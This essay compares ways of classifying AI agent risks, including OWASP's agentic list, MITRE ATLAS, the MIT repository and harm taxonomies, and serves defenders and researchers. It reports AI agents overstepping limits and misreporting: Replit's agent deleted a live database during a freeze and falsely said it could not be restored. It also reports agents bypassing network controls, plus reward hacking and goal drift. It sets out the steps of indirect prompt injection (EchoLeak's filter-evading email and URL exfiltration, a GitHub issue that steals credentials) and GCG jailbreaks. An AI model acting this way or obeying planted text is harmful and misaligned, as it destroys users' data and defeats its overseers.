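# Classifying AI agent risks by mechanism or by consequence, and what each classification hides

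## Three ways to sort the same agent failure

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps, calls tools and changes things outside the conversation. It can run a command, send a message or delete a file itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it. Software companies sell agents that write and deploy code, and office programs now include assistants that search an employee's mail and documents. A mistake or an attack can therefore reach real data before anyone approves the step.

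People who manage AI agent risks usually start from a list of categories. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) puts the number of AI risk taxonomies at 74 or more. They differ partly because some group failures by how they start, some by the part of the system where they arise, and some by the harm that follows. The choice matters because companies and researchers use the categories to decide what to test, what to fix first and which events to count.

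### One causal chain

Suppose an agent that books travel reads a hotel's web page. Someone has hidden an instruction on the page to pay a different account, and the agent makes the payment. The *mechanism* is how the failure comes about, here the planted instruction. The *component* is the part of the system where the failure arises, here the route by which web pages enter the model's input. In other cases it might be the agent's memory, one of its tools, or the link between two agents. The *failure mode* is what the agent does wrong as a result, here paying without authority. The *consequence* is the effect on people, organisations or society, here the traveller's loss of money.

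Each link leads to the next, but the links don't correspond one to one. The same hidden instruction could have made the agent leak a passport number. The traveller could also have lost the same money because the agent misread a currency, with no attacker involved. So a list that sorts failures by one link will separate cases that a list sorted by another link groups together.

Many lists mix categories from different points in the causal chain. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that labels each case on three axes, criticizes earlier schemes for treating "prompt injection" and "unauthorized access" as neighbouring categories, although the first is a source of risk and the second comes later in the chain. Exactly where the second belongs is evidently hard to decide, since the paper's introduction treats unauthorized access as a harm and its next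 section treats it as a failure mode.

### The EchoLeak and Replit cases

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and the other Office programs. Before it answers an employee's question, it searches the mail and files that the employee can see and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security startup Aim Security, found that an outsider could exploit this with a single email. The email contains instructions phrased as if for a human reader, so that Microsoft's filter for malicious prompts lets them through. When the employee later asks Copilot a question and the search pulls in the email, Copilot follows the instructions and puts sensitive data into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser automatically contacts that address, sending the data with the request. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak.

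The technique is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent obeys it. The attacker needs no access to the agent. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the technique in 2023 with hidden text on a web page, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) recount in *EchoLeak*, their case study of the Copilot flaw. The attack is hard to prevent because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. A database program can check that an input has the form of a date or a name, but nobody can write such a check for ordinary prose.

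Opinions differ on how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its type in a product and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who follows these attacks, called it an extended variant of something he had already seen in a dozen products. The new part seems to be that it required no click. Nobody is known to have used it. Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025, Aim published in June, and Microsoft said its customers were unaffected, as Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*.

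In the second case, an agent harmed its user without an attacker being involved. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran commands that wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried the rollback function and it worked, as he wrote in a post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

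Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable".

### How near the cases are by mechanism and component

The two cases have very different mechanisms. EchoLeak requires an adversary to write an email designed for the attack, whereas no attacker triggered the Replit deletion, which makes it a *no-adversary failure*.

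"Indirect prompt injection" is also the more informative label. It describes what happened in EchoLeak fairly precisely, because the people who found the flaw had built the attack. "No adversary" only rules out an attacker, and why the agent issued those commands remains unclear. When Lemkin asked, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the agent wrote it on request after the event and was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Anyone who sorts by mechanism will often meet this problem with accidents, which may not have an author or a method as attacks do.

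The result of sorting by component depends on how finely one divides the system. EchoLeak got past an input filter, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and a browser rule about which sites the page may contact. It got past the browser rule by using one of Microsoft's own services. Willison attributes the fault to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. On his account no single part is to blame, so the failure fits poorly into a scheme that assigns each case to one component.

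In the Replit case, an agent working on a draft of the application could write to the live application's database. Lemkin also concluded that users had no way to enforce a freeze on such platforms, and reported that the agent broke his again seconds after he said so. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, with no technical control to enforce it.

A coarse list could therefore put both cases under "the model", since Copilot followed text it should have ignored and Replit's agent did the opposite. It could also put both under "permissions". Reddy and Gujral count Copilot's retrieval of the outside email as a breach of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. Giving Replit's agent power over live data during a coding session breaks the same rule. A finer list would separate the cases, because Copilot lacked a boundary inside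 the prompt between text from strangers and text from colleagues, while Replit lacked one between two databases.

### Consequence in two traditions

Whether the consequences are alike depends on who is looking. Computer security and AI risk research have different habits here.

Security people sort failures by threat and by the system property it damages. The best-known list of threats is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out in *The threats to our products*, a memo on what Microsoft's product teams should look for at the design stage. Adam Shostack, who helped those teams with this work, later paired each threat with the property it damages.

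| STRIDE threat | What happens | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone impersonates a person or a system | Authentication |
| Tampering | Someone modifies data or code | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Someone denies having done something | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Information reaches someone without the right to see it | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Users lose service, or get worse service | Availability |
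| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers without authorization | Authorization |

Three of these properties make up the older, simpler triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* defines them as follows: confidentiality means that only the intended people can access data; integrity means that only appropriate people change data and systems, and in appropriate ways; and availability means that systems are ready when needed.

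STRIDE includes both mechanisms and consequences. Spoofing is mostly a way to gain access, while information disclosure is mostly a result, and Kohnfelder and Garg note that spoofing can lead to disclosure. But the categories cover only what happens within the computer system. If a file containing someone's medical history is exposed, STRIDE has a category for the exposure but not for the harm to that person.

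On the triad, EchoLeak and Replit have little in common. EchoLeak's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has "information disclosure" in its title. Microsoft rated the damage to confidentiality high, to integrity low and to availability none. The Replit deletion damaged integrity and, until Lemkin restored the data, availability. Nobody reported that the agent had shown his records to an outsider.

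STRIDE partly covers the Replit case. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", and they list data corruption by faulty code under tampering. But the agent had valid access and used it badly. The closest match for that in their memo, written 26 years earlier, is the "rogue administrator", which they place outside the six categories, among the problems that software alone cannot solve. They add that the administrator usually does the damage by accident, so the description fits a coding agent fairly well.

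AI risk research classifies failures by who is harmed and how. For example, a person loses money, a company loses its reputation, or a public debate fills with falsehoods. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the Replit case under the name of the party it harmed. Similarly, the entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), gives the affected stakeholder as "business" and the harm as economic or property harm, plus reputational harm.

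A successful EchoLeak attack would plausibly have received the same labels, because the victim would be a business, and losing confidential files to a stranger would cause it economic and reputational harm. Classifying by who gets hurt therefore groups together two cases from opposite ends of the triad.

EchoLeak hurt nobody, so it would not appear in a list of *realized harm*, meaning harm that a real party suffered. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue that holds both cases, marks it as demonstrated only. Harm labels can also mislead when the account behind them is inaccurate. The OECD's AI-written explanation of its Replit labels refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back. A scheme that graded cases by severity would probably have rated this one too high.

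### When a classification hides something

We can test any of these schemes by asking how someone would respond to the cases in each category. A classification hides a difference when it groups together cases that need different responses, and it hides a case when none of its categories cover that case.

The category "economic and reputational harm to a business" hides the fact that the two failures need different fixes. For flaws like EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating outside text from internal documents in the prompt, along with better input and output filters. Masad announced separate databases for development and live use, a better rollback function, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's documentation now describes the database separation as standard. Separate databases would not have stopped Copilot from obeying the email, and Lemkin's project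 contained no malicious prompt for a filter to catch.

A list of attacks omits the Replit case, while a list of realized harms omits EchoLeak. Omitting EchoLeak would have mattered, because the problem came back. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) covers a leak that the security firm Varonis found in the same product, and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) covers another that Microsoft patched in August 2026. EchoLeak used an email, but in both later cases the attacker used a crafted web address.

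One response is to make the categories finer, as Itay Ravia (2025) argues in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Aim's own account of the flaw. He compares it to the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows on the stack, the region of memory that tracks which function called which, they could develop a specific defence called the "stack canary", a known value that the program checks for damage before it continues. Ravia wants a similar subcategory within prompt injection, the "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. Aim sells protection against such violations, so it has an interest in the name catching on, but the argument doesn't depend on the product, because a new category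 is worth having if a new defence comes with it.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to leaks of personal data. A model may repeat details that somebody typed into its prompt or details that it memorized in training. Their audit method gives prompt leaks its worst severity rating once the leak rate reaches 60%, but gives memorized leaks that rating at 30%, because a user who typed the details in has at least some idea of the exposure. A single category for "personal data leak", with one threshold, would hide this difference.

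The test does not give everyone the same answer, because whether two failures need different responses depends on who has to respond. An engineer at Microsoft and an engineer at Replit had almost no work in common, but an insurer that covers the cost of data incidents might reasonably price both incidents under one heading and would lose little by doing so.

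## Sorting by attack mechanism or system component

The best-known lists of agent risks come from computer security. They group risks by how an attack works or by the part of the system where it gets in, and they are written for people who have to build or repair systems. The most widely used is probably the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit community of software security practitioners.

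### The OWASP Top 10

OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers, companies and practitioners contributed to the list over more than a year, and that a board with members from bodies such as NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed it. The entries grew out of incidents and demonstrations. In their launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario name a known case for six of the ten categories, including EchoLeak for goal hijacking and Replit for rogue agents.

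*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides, gives an example of every category, some real and some invented, which the table condenses. The last column shows whether each category's name refers to a mechanism, a component or an effect (anything later in the causal chain). These labels are not OWASP's, and a few are debatable.

| Category | Example | What the name picks out |
|---|---|---|
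| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An email hides an instruction, and Copilot sends earlier messages to an outsider | Mechanism |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | A crafted request makes an agent treat valid records as "old" and delete them | Component (tools) and effect |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | A powerful access token leaks to a weaker agent, and an attacker uses that agent to delete a code repository | Mechanism |
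| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool returns text that leads the agent into operations nobody wanted | Component (third-party parts) |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | AutoGPT, an early agent, runs a script because a web page told it to | Effect |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants text in Gemini's long-term memory, and its answers are wrong weeks later | Mechanism and component (memory) |
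| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker registers a fake agent and intercepts instructions between real ones | Component (links between agents) |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One security agent raises a false alarm, and others shut down the network | Effect |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An agent assures a finance clerk that a payment passed its checks, and the clerk approves a fraud | Mechanism |
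| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Replit's agent deletes a live database | Effect |

Only three of OWASP's ten category names are purely mechanisms, and mixing them with other kinds of names makes the categories overlap. In at least five of the examples (ASI01, ASI02, ASI04, ASI05 and ASI06), the attacker starts by feeding the agent crafted text. Anyone sorting strictly by mechanism might put all five under prompt injection. OWASP separates them by where the text has its effect, which could be the agent's goal, its tools, its code runner or its memory. That distinction is sensible for an engineer, but it allows one incident to fit several categories. Kumar and colleagues, who index their incident catalogue by the ten categories, let an incident have several codes from this list.

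Sotiropoulos also shows how a company might use the categories to get a shorter list of things to check, based on the kind of agent it runs. For an assistant like Microsoft 365 Copilot, he would focus on goal hijacking, memory poisoning and trust exploitation. For coding tools such as Replit, he drops memory poisoning and adds tool misuse, code execution and rogue agents.

### Cascading failures and rogue agents

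The two categories that fit worst are ASI08 and ASI10, because both describe what happens after something has already gone wrong.

A cascading failure is a fault that spreads from one agent to others. OWASP's definition, which the security vendor Adversa AI quotes, concerns the spread of faults "rather than their origin". Snyk's training page *Cascading Failures* adds that a problem that stays within one agent or one input usually belongs in another category. So a poisoned memory entry is ASI06 if the damage stays within one agent, and also ASI08 if other agents act on it. In Sotiropoulos's example, the false alarm could come from an attacker or from the model's own mistake. His slide on how cascading failures happen repeats his slide on memory poisoning nearly word for word. This is presumably a mistake, but it is easy to make because a cascade can start in almost any way.

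Other papers put cascades elsewhere in the causal chain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats them as a mechanism in which each agent trusts the output of the one before it, so a compromise can reach agents that were never attacked directly. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), whose framework runs from system elements through failure modes to hazards, mentions cascades under "misrepresentation", which it describes as an outcome.

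Even so, ASI08 is a useful category. Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits and separation between groups of agents to keep faults from spreading far. These controls work regardless of what caused the fault, and someone examining only the first agent would miss them.

ASI10 is harder to defend. Sotiropoulos defines rogue agents as "compromised or malicious", yet his example is Replit, where nobody had compromised anything. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's glossary entry, resolves this by defining the category by how an agent behaves after it diverges, whatever the cause. Kumar and colleagues go further and include agents that an attacker operates. The category then covers Replit's agent, a criminal's own hacking agent, and an office assistant hijacked by a planted email. Replit's remedy of separate databases would do little for a criminal's target, who can't control how the criminal's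 agent runs.

One argument for keeping the category is that analysts can use it when they don't know the cause. Sotiropoulos writes that Replit's agent had hallucinated a maintenance task, while the agent told Lemkin that it had panicked. An analyst who doesn't know whether either explanation is true can still record that the agent acted outside its authority, but couldn't place the case in a category based purely on cause.

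### Four layers of an agent

Sorting by component requires deciding only where the weakness lies. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, built a list of this kind from 85 papers. They identified 23 candidate categories by noting the main attack mechanism in each paper, then merged these into 13 types over three rounds.

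They then grouped the types into four layers. The perception layer takes in everything the agent reads, from user messages to web pages. The brain layer handles reasoning and planning and tracks goals. The action layer calls tools and runs code, and the interaction layer carries messages between the agent, other agents and shared stores of information. Each type goes in the layer where the weakness arises, even if the damage appears in another. EchoLeak would count as indirect prompt injection and go in the perception layer, although the data left through Copilot's answer.

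Hossain and colleagues chose components over attack names because researchers use the names inconsistently. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence of this in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, for which they used a language model to extract attacks from 932 security papers. The most frequently mentioned attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appeared under 29 names across 376 papers. GCG is an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when someone adds the string to it. Another attack, AutoDAN, had 11 names across 259 papers. The team had to curate more than 50 clusters of variant names by hand to reduce 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks.

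Some of the 29 names probably differ only in spelling or abbreviation, so the figure may exaggerate how confused researchers are. Even so, anyone who counts names will overestimate the number of attacks, and anyone who searches for only one name will miss papers and may reinvent a defence that somebody has already tested. Conversely, Iyer and colleagues found that 60 of their own categories each covered ten or more different techniques, and a single category for altered images covered 126.

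Grouping by component helps only partly, because the 13 types inside the layers are still named attacks. Hossain and colleagues also place some of them inconsistently. Memory poisoning is in the interaction layer in their text but in the brain layer in their tables, and poisoned knowledge bases are in the interaction layer in one table and the brain layer in the other. The number of types also varies, with 13 in the text, 15 in one table and 14 in the other.

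These inconsistencies look like drafting errors, but both unstable types concern stored information, which is hard to place. An agent's memory is part of how it reasons, and it is also an outside store that other parties can write to. A second reviewer independently classified 15 of the papers and agreed with the first 94% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging, but only three of the 85 papers dealt with memory poisoning, so the 15 may have included none of them.

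Effects that cross layers are a bigger problem for the scheme. Hossain and colleagues write that their tables mark these effects, but the tables give only each attack's primary layer. They also conclude that agents are insecure because weak isolation lets a vulnerability in one layer spread to the others. If that is right, a table with one layer per attack omits what an engineer most needs to know, which is how the attack spreads between layers.

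*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a security study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, matches reported flaws to standard types of software weakness and concludes that the types don't fully explain why the flaws are dangerous. Text from a stranger influences the agent's reasoning, which triggers a tool that reaches sensitive files. If the agent also keeps poor logs, nobody can reconstruct what happened. If four teams each own one of these flaws, each team might consider its own minor.

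### What Cisco, MITRE and NIST take as the unit

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts threats first by what the attacker wants. It lists 19 attacker objectives, divided into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Each technique appears under only one objective, although the authors acknowledge that many serve several. Detection evasion, for example, is listed under supply chain compromise but helps with nearly all the other objectives. Some of the objectives also look more like means to other goals. An attacker who jailbreaks a model, getting it to ignore its safety rules, presumably wants something from it afterwards.

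MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, catalogues attacks on AI systems by technique in ATLAS. It groups the techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version, and the catalogue has grown since. MITRE also grades the "maturity" of each technique, starting with "feasible" for one that has worked in a research setting. The grade measures how good the evidence is, not how much damage the technique does.

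NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (2025) classifies attacks by a combination of the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev, its lead author, lists the attacker's goals as disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. These are close to the security triad, so the taxonomy, like STRIDE, records only consequences for the system.

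### An engineer, a test and a fix

The argument for all these lists is that their categories identify work somebody can do. Hossain and colleagues argue that the people who design a component can concentrate on its vulnerabilities. A team that maintains an agent's code runner can look up code injection and sandbox escape, in which code breaks out of the isolated environment meant to contain it, and ignore most of the rest. The team could not tell from a category such as "financial loss" whether it had anything to do.

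Classifying by mechanism also helps defenders decide what to block and what to test. MITRE (2026) mapped security incidents involving OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and looked for the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint should stop several attacks. In a later project, MITRE (2026) wrote code that imitates attacks, beginning with prompt injection against companies' chatbots, and planned to add it to Caldera, its tool for simulating attackers. Techniques are specific enough to script, whereas a tester would have to choose a technique before scripting an attack that causes "reputational harm."

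*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* organizes its six threat categories by mechanism explicitly so that readers can tell from each category which countermeasure to use. Much of the OWASP list also works this way. For fake or altered messages between agents, Sotiropoulos recommends signing the messages and having each agent prove its identity to the other. He recommends signed manifests and pinned versions for third-party tools, and checking text before the agent stores it in memory. According to the OECD summary, NIST pairs each category of attack with mitigations and assesses their limits.

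Chang and colleagues, who are promoting their own framework, consider the OWASP list too coarse for choosing controls and object that ATLAS doesn't prescribe any. The second objection seems overstated, since the September 2025 version of ATLAS contained 26 mitigations. The first is stronger, because "tool misuse" covers so many situations that an engineer would still have to work out which tool, permission and sequence of calls to worry about.

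A component list also shows where research is lacking. Of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 56 dealt with the perception layer and only four with the action layer. They found no dedicated method for detecting sandbox escape. They suspect that much of the imbalance is due to convenience, because a researcher can test prompts through a model's public interface but has to build a working system to test what happens when an agent runs code.

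### What these lists hide

These categories most obviously omit the person who gets hurt. In Sotiropoulos's examples, goal hijacking, tool misuse and supply chain attacks can all lead to stolen data. A regulator counting data leaks would have to search all three categories, and would find cases in each where nothing leaked. Sotiropoulos's payment example ends when the clerk approves the fraud, and the category doesn't record who lost the money.

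A related difficulty is that one attack can cause many harms. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who asks an agent to summarize recent issues on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and update some documentation. One issue contains a hidden instruction to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the folder that holds the project's history. The agent has the developer's access, so it does all of this. The two losses need different repairs, because someone has to cancel the stolen credentials quickly and restore the deleted history from a backup. "Indirect prompt injection" describes the cause of both losses, but it would be equally accurate if the hidden text had only changed the tone of the summary.

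Chen and colleagues use nine failure classes that can overlap, and failure type is only one of their six dimensions, so they evidently don't expect a single label to be enough.

Some of these lists omit failures that have no attacker. The Replit deletion plainly involved the action layer, but it fits none of the types in Hossain and colleagues' review because every type is an attack. This limit comes from the papers the reviewers collected. Sorting by component does not require it, and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* includes tools that fail or prove inadequate.

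Mechanism lists can also include such failures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has a category for goal drift and specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the wording of its task but not the intention. In its example, an agent told to resolve all pending grievances in a category also closes those that should have stayed open. Filtering for malicious prompts would not help. The paper recommends monitoring outcomes against what people intended, and then specifying the task better.

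For this reason, the second version of Cisco's framework, introduced in *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, adds an objective called "Agentic Autonomy Failures" for agents that go wrong without any identifiable outside instruction. Its three techniques are excessive agency, goal drift and reward hacking, in which the agent games the measure of its success. Cisco puts the Replit case under excessive agency and argues for separating these failures from attacks because they need different controls. "Objective" no longer fits well as the name for the top level, because these cases involve no attacker.

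The same update merged jailbreaks with prompt injection because Cisco expected researchers to disagree about the hardest cases, though it gives no figures. Cisco also reused the codes, so labels stored from the first version can be misread. For example, AITech-2.1 meant a jailbreak in December 2025 and now means excessive agency.

These lists also give little information about severity. OWASP (2025) presents its ten risks as the most critical, so severity presumably influenced the selection, but a single category can still contain both trivial and disastrous cases. Cisco's examples vary widely in severity. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents running with reduced safeguards had coordinated through an unauthorized message board, bypassed network controls and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cisco labels this reward hacking combined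 with excessive agency, so it shares a label with the deletion of one customer's database, which the customer got back.

Defenders of these lists can reasonably reply that a category was never meant to measure severity and that a separate score can do so. Kumar and colleagues say they use the OWASP categories as an index, not as a severity score. OWASP has a scoring system for agents, but it covers a somewhat different list of ten risks, with no entry for rogue agents. Hossain and colleagues add a severity column and rate only code injection and sandbox escape as critical. Scoring severity separately lets a company revise its view of how bad an attack would be without reclassifying every case.

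The reply works for severity, but Hossain and colleagues base their severity scores on the worst cases in the literature. The hidden instruction on GitHub would therefore get the same rating whether the agent can only read public pages or has the developer's credentials and full control of the machine. A better score requires knowing what the agent can access and who would be harmed if it went wrong, and neither the mechanism nor the component provides that information.

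## Sorting by consequence

Some classifications group risks by the harm that results, which lists of attacks and components mostly leave out. Whoever designs such a classification has to decide whose harm counts, which kinds of harm to list, and what evidence is enough to record that a harm occurred.

### Whose harm counts, and on what evidence

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) probably gives the broadest answer to whose harm counts. It lists seven classes of victim: individuals, groups, institutions, non-human life, natural systems, built systems such as roads and software, and abstract things such as democratic norms. It even includes the dead, whose reputations someone could misuse. A narrower list can easily miss people. If a company's agent emails a customer a false accusation about a third person, a list that covers only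 the company and its customers leaves out the person accused.

Anyone sorting by consequence must also decide how far to follow the effects. In the Replit case, Lemkin temporarily lost his data and presumably some working time, and Replit's reputation suffered. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) warns that separating primary effects from secondary and tertiary ones is harder than it first appears. It also notes that without reporting rules, developers have little incentive to admit harms, because admitting them could bring legal and financial trouble.

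The kinds of harm also vary between countries. For *KSAFE-MM*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) adapted an English-language safety benchmark for Korea. It tests models that read images and text, not agents. They mapped its 13 categories onto a list of 11 and added material for categories that the original didn't cover. Only 8–10% of the questions had any cultural content, so they built a second set from Korean sources. In one failure they describe, a model falsely linked North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising. This could count as misinformation in an English-language list, but people writing such a list would be unlikely to think of testing for it.

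The decision about evidence is probably the hardest of these. OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) classifies actual harm as an incident, a serious incident or a disaster, and potential harm as a hazard or a serious hazard. By these definitions, the Replit deletion is an incident and EchoLeak is a hazard. Other schemes use screening questions. Analysts apply a harm scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University to cases in the AI Incident Database. One question is whether a report is about a study of training data rather than the AI itself, because flawed data doesn't necessarily lead to harm.

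*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm is unavoidable. Editors who insisted on certainty would have to leave out many real cases, but those with a looser rule will sometimes record harms that didn't happen, such as the "permanent" data loss in the OECD's Replit entry.

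### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is probably the most comprehensive collection of AI risk categories. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues wanted to combine AI risk frameworks into one system, but found two kinds that would not merge. Some explained how or why a risk arises, while others listed specific hazards and harms. Their 2024 preprint, *The AI Risk Repository*, gives the example of "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", which has no counterpart among narrower categories such as "Noisy Training Data". The team therefore built two taxonomies and classified the risks under both.

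The *domain taxonomy* sorts risks by subject. It has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The *causal taxonomy* records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%, and 62% arise after deployment. These percentages are based on entries in published lists, so they reflect which risks the lists' authors considered, not how often anything goes wrong.

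The domain taxonomy also mixes harms with causes and system properties. "Malicious actors" is a cause, and "lack of transparency" is a property of a system that may or may not hurt anyone. No subdomain obviously covers a business losing its data to a careless agent, since the socioeconomic subdomains cover matters such as inequality, competition between developers and weak governance. The Replit deletion would probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", which describes a possible reason for the loss. So someone searching the taxonomy for data loss, a fairly ordinary harm, could miss it.

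The AI Incident Database also separates causes from harms. It uses CSET's scheme for harms and another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, for the technology and processes behind an incident. Two groups therefore made this separation, one working from published risks and the other from reported events.

The repository has some limits as a tool for classifying new cases. A single reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team when necessary, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. The team also did not record likelihood, severity or interactions between risks.

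### Attributes and mechanisms

A plain list of harms doesn't show how bad each one is. Khan and Prithula address this in HARM66+, their list of at least 66 kinds of harm in 11 categories. They rank the categories by how hard the harm is to undo. Environmental harm comes first because an extinct species doesn't return, and financial or occupational harm comes last because compensation or a new job can often make up for it. They also rate how long each kind of harm lasts, from temporary to generational.

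Reversibility and duration are useful to record, but they depend on the case at least as much as on the category. HARM66+ puts "loss of business data" in a category that ranks tenth of 11 for irreversibility. That low ranking fits the Replit deletion, which Lemkin managed to undo, but the same deletion might have been permanent without a working rollback.

The duration ratings also seem to contain a mistake. Khan and Prithula list the categories in order of irreversibility but apparently give the durations in another order. Psychological harm, for example, is rated "short to medium" next to a note about restructuring and bailouts, while the note about trauma is several rows below. Anyone using the ratings should first match them to the right categories.

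Galdon Clavell and colleagues instead separate each risk from the ways it can appear. Version 3.0.0 of their Eticas taxonomy, from July 2026, has 70 active risks in 10 categories. Under each risk they list "mechanisms", a word they use more broadly than security researchers do. The mechanisms for discrimination include worse service for some groups and designs that exclude disabled people. These describe what the system does wrong more than how the failure starts.

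This taxonomy lists four mechanisms for leaks of sensitive information. A system may disclose data from a prompt, reveal memorized training data, mix up the data of different customers, or reveal the developer's instructions to it. Eticas has tests for only the first two. It keeps the other two in the entry as gaps, so an auditor can see that a good result doesn't cover them.

For the disclosure test, Galdon Clavell and colleagues used published results for GPT-4-0314, a model from March 2023, with email addresses in its prompt. The model revealed the address in none of the trials without an example of a leak, 51% of those with one example, and 84% of those with three. Eticas grades on the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. The average, 45%, would hide that a single example was enough to make the model's refusals unreliable. These results are a poor guide to current models,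 but the same procedure would work on a new one.

Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its mechanisms private, so outsiders can check its separation of harms from mechanisms in only a few worked examples. The top level of its taxonomy also mixes harms with other categories, since "Governance" concerns how an organization works and "Agentic AI" is a type of system.

Agent-SafetyBench, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues released in December 2024, applies a similar separation to agents. Its 2,000 test cases, set in 349 simulated environments, cover eight risk categories and ten failure modes. The risk categories include leaked data, lost property, physical harm, and breaches of law or ethics. The failure modes describe what the agent did wrong, such as calling a tool before it had the necessary information, ignoring a constraint it knew about, or trusting a tool's output too readily. *AgentDoG*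 also classifies harm on a separate axis.

The two lists work well together. Lemkin's insurer can learn what happened from the label "lost property", while Replit's engineers need "ignored a known constraint" to know where to look. Even so, one of the eight risk categories covers harmful or vulnerable code, which doesn't hurt anyone until someone runs it.

The table shows where EchoLeak and the Replit deletion might go in each scheme. The schemes' makers did not supply these placements, and several are debatable. Except in the OECD row, EchoLeak is placed as if an attacker had used the flaw.

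| Scheme | EchoLeak | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Actual or potential harm (OECD) | Hazard | Incident |
| Domain taxonomy (Slattery and colleagues) | Compromise of privacy, or security vulnerability | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Causal taxonomy (Slattery and colleagues) | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| HARM66+ (Khan and Prithula) | Exposure to cyberattack | Loss of business data |
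| Eticas (Galdon Clavell and colleagues) | Sensitive information leakage | Autonomous actions and tool use |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Leaked data | Lost property, through ignoring a known constraint |

### Lists of a few severe outcomes

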